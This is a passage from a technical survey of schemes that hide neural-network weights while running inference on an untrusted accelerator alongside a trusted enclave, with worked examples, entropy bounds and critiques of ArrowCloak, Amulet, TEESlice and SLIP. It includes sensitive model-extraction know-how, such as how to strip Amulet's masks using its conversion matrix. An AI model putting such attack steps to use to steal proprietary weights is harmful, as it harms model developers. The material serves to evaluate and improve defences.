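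ArrowCloak's equation also differs from LWE in several ways. Converting to whole numbers leaves its two sides on different scales, and its public matrix comes from the model's own weights, whereas LWE requires a random one. Its noise is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Wang and colleagues had checked that this change followed a bell curve and was spread widely enough, but the attack still matched every column in a BERT model whose 73 protected layers all passed both checks.

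#### More rank, more work

An obvious fix is to use more secret vectors. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tested this on BERT-Base using a task with two answers, so a copy that answered at random would agree with the original about half the time.

| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Copy agrees with original | Enclave's work, as a share of running the layers itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
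| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The mask does eventually make the copy useless, but by then the enclave is doing as much arithmetic as if it had no accelerator. (The last column counts operations and is not a measurement of running time.)

These figures are for one masked copy. If the enclave refreshed the mask, the argument with P and Q would apply whenever 4r is at most 768, the length of the shortest columns in BERT-Base. With a low-rank mask of r = 192, the enclave would do 37.5% of the full work to remove the mask, and four masked copies would in principle be enough to recover the weights exactly.

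### Defences that mix the columns

Since every one of these masks keeps the columns separate, the natural reply is to mix them. Zhou and colleagues propose a matrix M that replaces each pair of columns with two different combinations of the pair. In the example, M could have rows (1, 2) and (3, 7). The accelerator then stores WM, which has rows (17, 39) and (10, 21), and returns (91, 201). The inverse of M has rows (7, −2) and (−3, 1), so the enclave computes

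(7×91 − 3×201, −2×91 + 201) = (34, 19).

This takes two multiplications per output, however large the matrix is. A second matrix of the same kind mixes the rows, and the enclave applies a matching transformation to the input. With both in place, the accelerator holds

N⁻¹(W + S + L)M

and receives xN instead of x, where N and M are both secret.

Against this scheme, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as an attacker gets from the public model alone. The scheme took about as long to run as ArrowCloak, at 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT-Base compared with 923. The GPU accounted for only about 5 of those 903 milliseconds in Zhou and colleagues' prototype. The rest went to masking, unmasking and moving data, so masks that need few multiplications can still be slow in practice.

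Across nine combinations of model and task, the copies averaged 1.00 times the accuracy of copies made from the public model alone, with a range of 0.78 to 1.31. A ratio below 1 means that the masked weights misled the attack, so a sensible attacker would ignore them and start from the public model. Counting those cases as 1 raises the average to about 1.06. With one run per case, the gain above 1 could be chance, or the masked weights could still be leaking some information.

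More importantly, Collapse works by finding columns that have kept their direction, and the new scheme is designed to remove them. Zhou and colleagues leave an adapted attack to future work. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed to stop, but a different attack broke it a year later. An adapted attack might exploit how few columns the new scheme mixes at a time. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 possible pairs, so a computer could compare each with the public model, although the mixing of rows would complicate this.

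Mixing more columns together would make guessing harder, but it also requires more computation. An older scheme, GroupCover, divides the columns into k groups and mixes each group thoroughly. The enclave then does about 1/k of the work of the full multiplication, so Wang and colleagues do not count it as lightweight. GroupCover also groups similar columns together, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the public model may therefore help an attacker guess which columns belong to the same group.

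#### MirageNet

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, propose a cheaper alternative to GroupCover for convolutional networks, which process images with small grids of weights called kernels. A kernel plays the same role here as a column of W. The scheme generates several random kernels K₁, …, K_k and a secret combination of them,

p = c₁K₁ + … + c_kK_k.

It subtracts p from every real kernel in the layer, adds decoy kernels, and shuffles the order. The accelerator applies all the kernels, including the random ones, to the image. The enclave then combines the results for K₁, …, K_k using its secret coefficients and adds the total back to each real result.

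Zheng and colleagues report that copies stolen under the scheme were 0.56 times as accurate as black-box copies. The ratio was 1.14 for copies stolen under GroupCover and 2.60 for copies of an unprotected model. The scheme did not reduce the model's accuracy, and it ran at 71% of the speed of a system without masks, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

There is reason to doubt the security figure. In the published algorithm, every kernel in a layer has the same p subtracted from it. For two real kernels W₁ and W₂, the adversary can compute

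(W₁ − p) − (W₂ − p) = W₁ − W₂,

and the mask is gone. This is a rank-one mask like ArrowCloak's, except that it adds the same multiple of the secret vector everywhere, which makes it simpler to remove. The shuffling remains, but shuffling alone did not protect TransLinkGuard. Zheng and colleagues tested attacks that match kernels by similarity, look for decoys statistically, or retrain a copy, and none of these subtracts one kernel from another. The preprint also seems unfinished. Its abstract gives the reduction in overhead as 16%, followed by the note "replace with the concrete value or percentage". Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a highly adaptive attacker with many labelled queries may still do as well as a black-box attack, and they have not yet extended the scheme to the attention blocks of language models.

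#### Fewer trips to the enclave

Other schemes use more thorough mixing but save time by using the enclave less often. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) mixes columns in several rounds, with a random reordering between rounds. The transformed activations pass through consecutive masked layers before they return to the enclave, and the scheme runs up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier ones. *Amulet* needs the enclave only twice per inference, however many layers the network has, so the accelerator must also carry out the non-linear steps on activations that are still disguised. *Amulet* claims provable security for the entire model.

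## Can one accelerator be kept from learning anything about the weights?

*Amulet* makes the strongest claim of any single-accelerator scheme. It claims that an adversary with unlimited computing power who sees everything outside the enclave learns nothing about the weights beyond what the model's answers reveal. Whether any scheme can achieve this depends first on how many secret bits the enclave keeps.

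### A secret as long as the model

The *entropy* of a secret W, written H(W), is the average number of bits needed to specify it, given what everyone already knows. A number drawn uniformly from 256 possibilities has an entropy of 8 bits. H(W | V) is the entropy W still has for someone who has seen V.

Let V be the data that the enclave places outside, such as the masked weights, and let K be all the secrets it keeps inside. V and K together determine W, because the enclave must be able to compute xW for every x. When x = (1, 0, …, 0), the answer is the first row of W. When x = (0, 1, 0, …, 0), it is the second row, and so on. Anyone who had both V and K could simulate these queries and write down the whole matrix, so H(W | V, K) = 0. Therefore

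H(W | V) ≤ H(W, K | V) = H(K | V) + H(W | V, K) = H(K | V) ≤ H(K).

Perfect secrecy means that seeing V does not lower the entropy of W at all, so H(W | V) = H(W), and

H(K) ≥ H(W).

The enclave must keep at least as many secret bits as the weights contain. This is Shannon's theorem on key length, with the weights as the message. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) covers messages made of symbols from a finite set, so the theorem applies to weights stored as whole numbers.

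Counting the candidates for W in the example modulo 11 shows the same thing. There are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible two-by-two matrices. If the enclave only shuffles the columns, it has two possible keys, so anyone who sees the stored matrix has at most two candidates for W. Multiplying each column by a secret non-zero factor leaves at most 100 candidates, adding a secret matrix of rank one or zero leaves 1,441, and using a dense mask R leaves all 14,641.

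Settling for slightly less than perfect secrecy barely shortens the key. In *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited*, Dodis gives an inequality that allows for both leaks and errors. In the notation used here, it is

H(K) ≥ H(W) − H(W | V, K) − I(W; V),

where I(W; V) is the number of bits that V reveals about W. A scheme that leaks a million bits can therefore have a key a million bits shorter, but no more than that. Dodis also proves that a shorter key requires two concessions at once. The designer must assume that the attacker's computing power is limited and must accept some chance, however small, that the attacker succeeds. Against an unlimited attacker, even a scheme that allowed a distinguishing advantage of one half would save only one bit of key.

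The bound still holds if the mask is refreshed, even though refreshing uses more random numbers in total. The first masked copy and the first key together determine W, so an adversary with unlimited computing power who recorded only that copy has at most H(K) bits of uncertainty about W. Later copies can only reduce that uncertainty.

#### Encrypted storage

A 256-bit encryption key has at most 256 bits of entropy, and so does any longer string that an enclave generates from it. A model encrypted on disk with such a key is therefore only computationally secret, even if the enclave never uses an accelerator.

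The same applies to the way models usually reach a device. In *Amulet*, the device downloads an encrypted model, and the enclave then receives the decryption key through attestation. An adversary with unlimited computing power could record the download and decrypt it, regardless of any masks the enclave applied later. For perfect secrecy, the developer would have to send each enclave a random key several gigabytes long by some other secure route.

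### How far the cheap masks fall short

The counts below are for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with 8-bit weights and masks modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1.

| Secret | Entropy in bits, at most |
|---|---|
| The weights | 134 million |
| Column permutation | 43,000 |
| Column scaling | 127,000 |
| Rank-2 mask | 508,000 |
| Dense mask R | 520 million |

A permutation of 4,096 columns has 4,096! possibilities, or about 43,000 bits. Scaling uses one 31-bit factor per column, and a rank-2 mask uses two pairs of vectors, or 16,384 numbers. The permutation, scaling and mask together come to 678,000 bits, about 0.5% of what perfect secrecy requires.

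The column-mixing defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed also falls short. Each of its two mixing matrices is a sum of two terms, and each term is a permutation combined with a set of scale factors, which gives at most 340,000 bits per matrix. With both matrices and a rank-2 mask, the total is about 1.2 million bits, still under one per cent. Attackers may never find a practical way to break the defence, but its security can only be computational.

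A long key is necessary for secrecy but does not guarantee it. A mask of rank 529 uses slightly more random bits than the weights contain, but leaves 3,567 of each column's 4,096 dimensions exposed.

Hiding a whole model requires a long key. Eight billion 8-bit weights contain up to 64 billion bits, or 8 GB. A TrustZone enclave with 64 MB could hold less than one per cent of a key that long.

#### When the adversary already knows something

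The 134 million bits are an upper limit, which the weights reach only if all their possible values are equally likely. A public base model lowers H(W), which then measures only the entropy that remains for someone who has that model. If fine-tuning moves each 8-bit weight by at most one step up or down, each weight has three possible values and at most 1.58 bits of entropy, so the layer has at most 27 million bits. This is a fifth of the original figure but still 39 times the entropy of the permutation, scaling and rank-2 mask combined.

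The enclave also doesn't need to hide what the owner can learn through black-box access to the model, but this lowers the requirement only slightly for a language model that returns only text. One token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a million tokens could lower the 64-billion-bit requirement by at most 17 million bits.

### What a longer key would buy

The bound limits storage, not speed. An enclave that can store a key R as large as W can hide W perfectly by masking it as W + R, but it must then compute xR itself for every query. The question is whether another scheme with an equally long key would need less work.

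A simple argument gives a weak lower bound on how many bits of its key the enclave must read per query. Suppose the data V stored outside the enclave reveals nothing about W, and the enclave reads only t bits of its key K while answering a query x. Someone who has V but not K could try all 2ᵗ values of those bits, simulate the enclave and the accelerator each time, and get at most 2ᵗ candidates for xW. Since V carries no information about W, it carries none about xW, so t must be at least H(xW).

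The enclave must therefore read about as many key bits as the answer contains. For the layer in the table, that is at most 127,000 bits per query, the length of one of Slalom's unmasking terms. A dense mask makes the enclave read 520 million bits, 4,096 times as many. The argument does not establish where the true minimum lies between these two figures. It also bounds only how much of the key the enclave must read, not how much arithmetic it must do.

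#### Bounds from private retrieval

The closest published limits concern *private information retrieval* (PIR), in which a client fetches one record from a server's database without revealing which one. If the client has no stored secret, the server has to read every record, because skipping one would reveal that the client did not want it. A client can avoid this full scan by preparing a secret hint in advance, much as Slalom's enclave prepares unmasking terms.

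*PIR with Client-Side Preprocessing* (Ishai, Shi and Wichs, 2024) proves a tradeoff between the size of this hint and the amount of traffic. For a database of n bits, a perfectly private scheme that answers t consecutive queries needs either a hint of at least t/2 bits or at least n/2 bits of traffic in total. This holds however the server encodes the database and however long it computes. The bound is almost tight, and any computational scheme that beats it implies the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which most of cryptography depends on.

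PIR hides the query but not the data. Lecture slides from Stanford contrast it with *oblivious RAM*, in which a client stores a database on a server and hides both its contents and the access pattern. Ishai and colleagues show that their bound also applies to oblivious RAM that does not assume encryption.

The bound applies to outsourced linear layers, because a scheme that perfectly hides both x and W can serve as a private database. A query with a single 1 in position i returns row i, and the client can pick out the bit it wants. But the resulting requirement is small. In the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, each query sends and receives 4,096 numbers modulo 2³¹ − 1, or 254,000 bits in total, so 264 queries exchange slightly less than half as many bits as the 134 million in the database. The enclave must therefore start with at least 132 secret bits, about the length of one encryption key.

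Yeo's *Lower Bounds for (Batch) PIR with Private Preprocessing* instead relates the hint to the server's work. If the server stores its n entries unencoded and the client has an r-bit hint, the number of entries read per query, multiplied by r, must be at least a constant times n. Wang and Ren (2024) give a single-server scheme that matches a generalised form of this bound up to constant factors. In outsourced inference, however, the server is the accelerator, which reads all of W for every query anyway. The scarce resource is the enclave's arithmetic, which none of these results bounds.

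Yeo also found an obstacle to proving stronger bounds. In a simple two-server scheme, each server arranges the database as a matrix and multiplies it by a vector from the client. Faster multiplication would give a faster retrieval scheme, so proving that no faster scheme exists, even if the servers can store the database in any form, would prove the online matrix-vector conjecture.

No published lower bound seems to relate the length of an enclave's key to the amount of arithmetic it must do online when the weights are secret. The claim that one accelerator cannot help with perfectly hidden weights has therefore not been proved in general, and is based on the failure of particular constructions, including W + R. The key-length bound does apply to every scheme, including *Amulet*.

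### Amulet's masks

In *Amulet*, the secret invertible matrices on either side of each W cancel between neighbouring layers. For the first two layers, the accelerator stores

Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁ and Q₁⁻¹W₂Q₂.

If the input arrives as XQ₀, the first product is XW₁Q₁, which already has the right mask for the second layer. The enclave therefore needs to mask only the input and unmask only the final result. (A further secret matrix P multiplies X from the left and mixes the inputs in a batch. For a single image, it is just one number.)

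Setting negative values to zero after mixing by Q₁ gives a different result from doing so before mixing, so the accelerator has to convert the activations first. The conversion removes Q₁ and produces several copies of each true activation, each multiplied by a different positive number, in a shuffled order. Setting negatives to zero works on these values because max(0, 3a) = 3 × max(0, a). The accelerator then converts the result back to masked form.

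On a laptop with SGX, *Amulet* took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the GPU and was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. The masked models gave the same classifications as the originals. These comparisons exclude the time the enclave spends preparing single-use material for each inference, which was 0.7 seconds for GPT-2-small. The masked version of the largest image network needed about three times as much storage as the original.

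Three theorems support the security claim, one each for the input layer, the later linear layers and the non-linear steps. In each case, the mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary observes is supposed to be zero, even after many queries.

#### Testing the theorems

The key-length bound alone contradicts these theorems. During an inference, the enclave's secrets are P, the first mask Q₀, the last mask Qₙ and a random pad T that it subtracts from the input. For ResNet-18 classifying small colour images into ten categories, P is one number. Q₀ has 9 entries because the images have three colour channels, Qₙ has 100, and T has 3,072. At 32 bits each, these 3,182 numbers total about 102,000 bits.

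The model has about 11 million weights. The enclave's secrets and the accelerator's data together determine every answer the model can give, so at most 102,000 bits of information about its function can stay hidden from the accelerator. Even if each weight contained only one bit, the key would be about a hundred times too short to hide them all. The intermediate masks, such as Q₁, contain many more random numbers, but no one needs them to recover the answers, so they do not count towards K.

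The proofs wrongly assume that any weight matrix W could have produced any stored matrix, given suitable masks. Multiplying by invertible masks never changes the rank, so the stored matrix always has the same rank as W. In the running example modulo 11, the second row of W, (7, 1), is nine times the first row, (2, 5), so W has rank one. If the left mask has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the right mask has rows (1, 2) and (3, 7), the stored matrix has rows (5, 5) and (10, 10), and also has rank one. From this, the adversary learns that W has rank one, which rules out all but 1,440 of the 14,641 possible matrices.

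If the masks were uniformly random invertible matrices modulo a prime, a single stored matrix would reveal only the rank of W. Rank reveals little about a real model, since trained matrices usually have full rank or close to it. But *Amulet* draws its masks from ordinary decimals between −1 and 1, so multiplying W by a thousand also makes the stored matrix a thousand times larger, which leaks information about the scale of W.

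Attention blocks leak more. A transformer adds the output of each attention block to its input, so both need the same mask N. For each attention head, the accelerator stores N⁻¹AS and S⁻¹BN, where A and B are two of the head's weight matrices and S is another mask. Multiplying the two stored matrices cancels S and gives

N⁻¹(AB)N.

This matrix has the same *eigenvalues* as AB, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it does not change. The device owner can therefore calculate numerical properties of the secret weights exactly, apart from rounding errors, without sending a query, and compare them with those of a public base model.

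#### What the non-linear step gives away

The theorem about non-linear steps also fails. Before setting negatives to zero, the accelerator holds the true activations in a shuffled order, multiplied by positive numbers. Positive activations stay positive, so the adversary can count what share of a layer's units are on for any input, which black-box access would not reveal.

BERT and GPT-2 use a smoother function called GELU, for which GELU(3a) is not 3 × GELU(a). *Amulet* therefore multiplies one copy of each activation by 1, so the accelerator holds the true activation values and only their order is secret.

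The conversion also exposes the masks themselves. Return to ordinary numbers, with W having rows (2, 5) and (7, 1), x = (3, 4) and xW = (34, 19). Let Q₁ have rows (1, 2) and (3, 7), and leave out the mask on the input side for now. The accelerator stores WQ₁, with rows (17, 39) and (10, 21), and computes (91, 201). Suppose the conversion should swap the two activations and multiply them by 3 and 2. The accelerator then needs a matrix C with rows (−6, 14) and (3, −6), which gives

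(91, 201)C = (57, 68) = (3×19, 2×34).

But nothing stops the adversary from multiplying the stored weights by C as well:

(17, 39)C = (15, 4) and (10, 21)C = (3, 14).

The columns of the result are (15, 3) and (4, 14), which are 3 × (5, 1) and 2 × (2, 7). These are the columns of W, swapped and rescaled. C removes the mixing by Q₁ because it is the inverse of Q₁ apart from a reordering and scale factors.

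*Amulet* splits its conversion into several matrices and makes several copies of each activation. But the accelerator holds all the matrices and the conversion is linear, so the adversary can feed the conversion one test vector at a time, work out how each output depends on the input, and keep one copy of each activation. The enclave reshuffles the activations for every inference, but Q₁ stays the same, so one inference is enough.

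The next layer is stored as Q₁⁻¹W₂Q₂. Multiplying it on the left by C⁻¹ removes Q₁⁻¹ and leaves the rows of W₂ in an order and at a scale that match the recovered first layer. The conversion after the second layer removes Q₂ in the same way. In a network whose units set negative values to zero, this order and scale don't affect the final answers. The adversary would therefore have a working copy of all the layers between the first and last non-linear steps, without needing a public base model or any labelled data.

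Only the two ends of the network would still have masks. Q₀ has nine entries in the ResNet example, and the owner can set up equations for it by choosing inputs and reading the converted activations. Qₙ never leaves the enclave, so the last layer stays mixed, but with ten categories the owner has only about a hundred unknown numbers to fit using the model's own labels.

*Amulet*'s tests would not detect this attack because they compare the statistical distribution of the masked weights with that of the originals, and the two look very different. No one else seems to have published an analysis of the scheme. The attack follows from the scheme's published equations but has not been tested experimentally. Rounding errors could make the recovered weights less accurate, although the scheme depends on the same conversions being accurate enough to preserve the model's answers.

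#### What protection is left

The masks still provide two protections, both weaker than the promised information-theoretic secrecy. They stop someone who copies the weight files from running or retraining them, and they make it harder to match columns directly with a public model, since every stored column is a mixture of many original ones.

A repaired version could use whole numbers modulo a prime and run each non-linear step in the enclave, so that the accelerator never receives the conversion matrix C. The enclave would then have to remove the mask Q₁ itself by multiplying the accelerator's answer by Q₁⁻¹. For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, Q₁⁻¹ is a dense matrix of the same size as W, so removing the mask takes the enclave as many multiplications as computing xW.

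## What if only a small part of the weights is secret?

A dense weight mask fails because the enclave has to multiply by a secret matrix as large as W. If the secret itself is small, the enclave can keep it and multiply by it directly. Suppose W = W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is public and only Δ is secret. Then

xW = xW₀ + xΔ,

and the accelerator computes the first term while the enclave computes the second. This is cheap if Δ has low rank. The algebra is that of the low-rank mask with the roles exchanged, since the low-rank matrix is now the secret and no longer its disguise. The key-length bound is no obstacle, because the enclave holds the whole secret.

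### TEESlice: divide first, then train

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a public model's weights a little, so any part that later goes to the accelerator carries traces of the private training. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), the paper that introduced TEESlice, says this is why earlier schemes failed, since they trained a model before dividing it. TEESlice instead freezes a public network, the *backbone*, and trains only small added pieces, called *slices*, on the private data.

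In the extended version of the scheme, Li and colleagues start with more slices than they intend to keep. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a nearby later layer. It is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds. Training gives each slice an importance factor that multiplies its output, and penalises complexity. The developer then repeatedly removes the slices with the smallest factors and retrains the rest, aiming to stay within 1% of the original model's accuracy. On the device, the slices and the non-linear steps run in the enclave, and the backbone's linear layers run on the accelerator.

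The activations passing between the enclave and the accelerator need masks even though the backbone is public. An adversary who could read them could run the public layer and subtract its output from the next activation to get the slice's contribution. With enough pairs of inputs and contributions, the adversary could recover the slice's weights. The enclave therefore adds a one-time mask r to each activation and later subtracts rW₀, as in Slalom. The accelerator receives only public weights and random-looking vectors, so an adversary who controls it learns nothing about the slices beyond what the model's answers reveal.

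Computing rW₀ takes as much work as running the layer, so the enclave has to prepare it in idle time or receive it from the developer's server. Li and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation, but their breakdown of running time lists only the slices (40%), moving data (36%), non-linear steps (21%) and the GPU (3%).

#### Stealing a TEESlice model

The main test covered five image networks on four datasets. The attacker knew the relevant public models and could label a set of images less than 1% the size of the developer's training set. The table shows the average accuracy of the stolen copies relative to that of copies made with black-box access alone.

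| Scheme | What the enclave protects | Accuracy of copies, relative to black-box |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.57 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps; the other layers are disguised | 4.56 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 4.27 |
| Soter | A random 20% of layers; the others are rescaled | 4.20 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.10 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.85 |
| TEESlice | Slices and non-linear steps | 1.32 |

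For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, copies were 31% accurate under TEESlice and 82% to 91% under the other five schemes. Black-box copies were 15% accurate. Leaked weights cannot explain the gap between 31% and 15%, because TEESlice's accelerator holds nothing derived from the private data. The gap more likely arose because the two attackers started from different public networks. When Li and colleagues varied the starting network for VGG16 on a harder dataset, the copy's accuracy ranged from 6% to 18%.

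TEESlice's enclave did 3.44% of the arithmetic on average, and at most 12.48%. The four rival schemes with an adjustable share had to put an average of 82% to 97% of the arithmetic in the enclave before an attacker's copies were as poor as those made with only black-box access. TEESlice's average relative accuracy loss was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which gained accuracy. The largest drop was from 81.0% to 76.5%, for ResNet34 on CIFAR-100. eNNclave, an earlier scheme that combined a public backbone with a private last layer, had an average loss of 34%.

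TEESlice replaces the developer's network instead of protecting it, and every replacement in these tests used ResNet18 as its backbone. The reported speedup of up to 56 times for VGG19 therefore comes partly from switching to a smaller network, since ResNet18 already runs six times as fast as VGG19 inside the enclave. With ResNet18 as the original, TEESlice processed 47 to 65 images a second, compared with 7.7 in the enclave alone and 289 on an unprotected GPU.

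#### Slices for transformers

For transformers, the slices use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that freezes each matrix W₀ and trains a low-rank matrix Δ that is added to it. On four image transformers with Δ of rank 4, the slices left after pruning accounted for about 0.09% of the model's arithmetic, and accuracy fell by 0.235% on average.

That share leaves out the products inside the attention mechanism, which multiply one activation by another. Suppose the enclave masks two activations q and k with random vectors r and s. The accelerator's result is

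(q + r)·(k + s) = q·k + q·s + r·k + r·s.

Only r·s is available in advance, so the enclave has to compute q·s and r·k while the user waits, which is twice the work of computing q·k directly. Keeping these products in the enclave would add roughly 4% of the total arithmetic to its work for a standard-sized image in one of the smaller models tested, and more for long texts. Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention steps with a version that multiplies activations only by fixed weights. They acknowledge that this version performs worse, so the steps to replace are chosen during training.

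### SLIP: a small secret inside a finished model

TEESlice needs a public model to build on. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for a small part of an existing model worth hiding. Its trusted side is usually the developer's cloud server, though it could be an enclave, and the untrusted side is the customer's device.

SLIP uses the *singular value decomposition*, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

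W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of v₁, v₂, …. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … run from largest to smallest, so the first pieces contribute most. In the language models that Refael and colleagues examined, these values fall quickly in important layers. SLIP keeps the first k pieces on the trusted side as a matrix T and gives the device the rest, E = W − T, in plain form.

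During a query, the trusted side sends x + r and receives (x + r)E. It has prepared rE in advance and computes xT itself, so

(x + r)E − rE + xT = xE + xT = xW.

For example, if W has rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) and k = 1, then both rows of T are (3, 3), and E has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If x = (3, 4) and r = (6, 9), and we ignore the modulus, the device receives x + r = (9, 13) and returns (−4, 4). The trusted side subtracts rE = (−3, 3) to get (−1, 1), then adds xT = (21, 21) to get (20, 22).

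The split doesn't reduce accuracy, because T and E add up to exactly W. With k = 50 and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, computing xT takes about 410,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Refael and colleagues split 70 of the 224 matrices in a simplified version of Llama 2 and calculated that the cloud would do 1.5% of the operations. Preparing rE takes additional work, which they call expensive.

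Their estimate of a 222-millisecond delay for a 32-token input is much too low. It includes the network's 35-millisecond delay only once, although data has to travel back and forth for each of the 70 matrices. It also assumes traffic of 1.848 million numbers, when the paper's own formula gives 18.48 million. Correcting both errors, with the same assumptions about bandwidth and hardware, gives a delay of more than five seconds. An enclave on the device would avoid most of this delay.

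### What the SLIP proof covers

The security argument covers both the messages that the device receives during queries and E, which the device has from the start. Refael and colleagues call a split *safe* if an efficient attacker with E and black-box access cannot build a noticeably better copy of the model than one with black-box access alone. They prove that SLIP protects the model if the split is safe. They hypothesize that language models have safe splits, and support this with experiments.

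*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) later formalised the protocol. It proves that, for networks that alternate linear layers and non-linear steps, a device that follows the protocol learns nothing from the messages that it could not have worked out from the input, the final answer and the exposed weights E. The proof describes a *simulator*, a program that receives only those three things and must convincingly imitate everything the device sees. The simulator replaces each masked activation with a uniformly random vector. Real masked activations are also uniformly random, so the imitation has the same distribution as the real view. If the masks are truly random, the proof needs no computational assumption.

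But the simulator is given E, so the theorem holds whatever E reveals. It would hold even if T were zero and the device had the entire model. Jain and colleagues define safety, assume it holds, and leave the evidence to the earlier paper. They also add a protocol for a device that cheats, in which the trusted side tests each answer with several secret random vectors. With t such vectors and L layers, a wrong final answer passes with probability at most L/pᵗ.

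The original design departs from the proof in two ways. When a split layer comes before an unsplit one, the trusted side sends the activation unmasked, which the simulator could not reproduce from what it has. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting every layer, which requires more communication. The original delay estimate also assumes that the cloud builds each mask from 50 sampled noise vectors. If these came from a fixed stock, the masks would have the weakness that Saini and colleagues exploited, and the theorem would not apply because it requires fresh uniform masks.

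### What the exposed part gives away

In the example, both rows of E are multiples of (1, −1). The hidden vectors must be at right angles to the exposed ones, so they can only point along (1, 1). The adversary then knows that all four entries of T are equal and only has to find their value.

Refael and colleagues noticed this problem for k = 1 and therefore require at least two hidden pieces. They argue that this leaves n − k + 1 degrees of freedom for an n-by-n matrix, but that count is wrong. (For k = 1 it gives n, although their own proof finds one.) An adversary with E knows n − k of the vectors on each side, so each hidden vector must lie in the k dimensions that remain. If the columns of U and V span those two k-dimensional spaces, which the adversary can compute from E, then

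T = UMVᵀ,

where only the k-by-k matrix M is unknown. With k = 50, M has 2,500 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. If all 70 split matrices were square, as the delay estimate assumes, 175,000 unknown numbers would protect the whole model. Matrices that are not square leave more unknowns, and rounding E would blur the two spaces, especially if W has some very small singular values of its own.

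An adversary who could read a layer's unmasked input and output would need only about 50 independent activations to solve for M. Without that access, the adversary can start with a guess for M and adjust it by training on ordinary data.

Refael and colleagues tested retraining, but without using this structure. They removed pieces from Phi-2, a small language model, and trained the exposed part on a public set of instructions. Versions that exposed 92% to 97.5% of the model did not recover, while versions that exposed more recovered more easily. They also found that removing fewer than ten pieces from certain layers in one block could ruin a model's predictions. The structured masks also ruined the predictions of models run as they were, but attackers still recovered the weights.

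SLIP is even weaker for a model fine-tuned from a public one. Since E = W − T, the exposed matrix is W under a low-rank mask, like the masks Zhou and colleagues attacked. They did not test SLIP, but an adversary could use the public model to make a first guess at the missing pieces.

### Relearning a small secret

TEESlice does not have this problem, because its exposed part contains no private information. But the adversary still has black-box access and the exact backbone, and a small secret is easier to relearn from the model's answers. One of the starting points in the TEESlice tests, a rank-4 LoRA on two matrices in each of a transformer's 12 blocks, has only about 147,000 parameters before pruning.

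Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, measured how well an attacker can copy an image transformer fine-tuned with rank-4 LoRA. The attacker knew the names of the categories, used an image generator to make pictures of them, and sent the model 10,000 queries. Copies built on the same backbone as the original reached 83% to 97% of its accuracy on five datasets. Copies built on a different backbone reached 47% to 76%, but that backbone had also been pretrained differently, so knowing the original's backbone doesn't explain the whole gap. Returning only labels gave a little protection, cutting one copy's accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 75% to 67%.

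These results don't contradict the TEESlice tests, because TEESlice claims only black-box protection and its tests mostly allowed far fewer queries. But they suggest that the enclave should also limit queries when the private part is small.

### When the whole model is secret

A developer who trained a model from scratch has no public W₀ to subtract. Using someone else's public model as the backbone wouldn't reduce the work, because two separately trained matrices generally differ in every direction. Their difference Δ would be as dense as W, and computing xΔ would take as much work as computing xW. The developer could instead use TEESlice to train new slices on the public backbone, but that would produce a different model, without the weights the developer paid to train.

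SLIP works on a model trained from scratch but reveals most of it to the device. With k = 50, the device receives 4,046 of the 4,096 pieces of a square matrix in plain form. Increasing k hides more but requires more computation on the trusted side. At k = 2,048, computing xT takes as many multiplications as computing xW, and M has 4.2 million unknown entries, a quarter as many as W.

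## Does a second accelerator make perfect hiding possible?

A dense mask R hides W perfectly, but the enclave is too slow to multiply every query by R. A single accelerator that held both W + R and R could recover W by subtraction. Two accelerators can divide the work, one holding W + R and the other R, as long as nobody combines the data they receive.

One accelerator stores W + R and the other stores R. For each query, the enclave draws a fresh input mask r and sends d = x − r to both. It subtracts the second answer from the first and adds rW, which it has prepared offline as in Slalom:

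d(W + R) − dR + rW = dW + rW = xW.

In the running example modulo 11, one accelerator stores the rows (6, 2) and (10, 0), and the other stores (4, 8) and (3, 10). With x = (3, 4) and r = (6, 9), both receive (8, 6). They return (9, 5) and (6, 3), which differ by (3, 2). Adding rW = (9, 6) gives (1, 8), which is xW. The numbers match those in the failed attempt to mask both sides with one accelerator, but the second accelerator now computes (6, 3) instead of the enclave.

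### Why each view alone is random

Suppose W has n rows and m columns, and the accelerator with W + R has handled k queries. Its view consists of one matrix and k vectors, plus its own results, which anyone could calculate from the rest. Now pick any matrix V and any vectors v₁, …, v_k. Whatever W is, exactly one R makes W + R equal to V. Whatever the activations are, exactly one choice of input masks turns them into v₁, …, v_k. The enclave draws R and all the input masks uniformly and independently, so

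Pr[view = (V, v₁, …, v_k)] = 1/p^(nm + nk).

Neither W nor any activation appears on the right-hand side. The view therefore has the same distribution for every model and every series of queries, so both the model and the queries are perfectly secret. The same argument applies to the accelerator that stores R.

The proof holds for any number of queries, even though R never changes. It also holds if an adversary chooses each query after studying the traffic from the previous one, because the enclave draws each input mask independently of everything before it. An adversary who also sees the model's answers learns nothing more from one accelerator's view, so it has only black-box access to the model.

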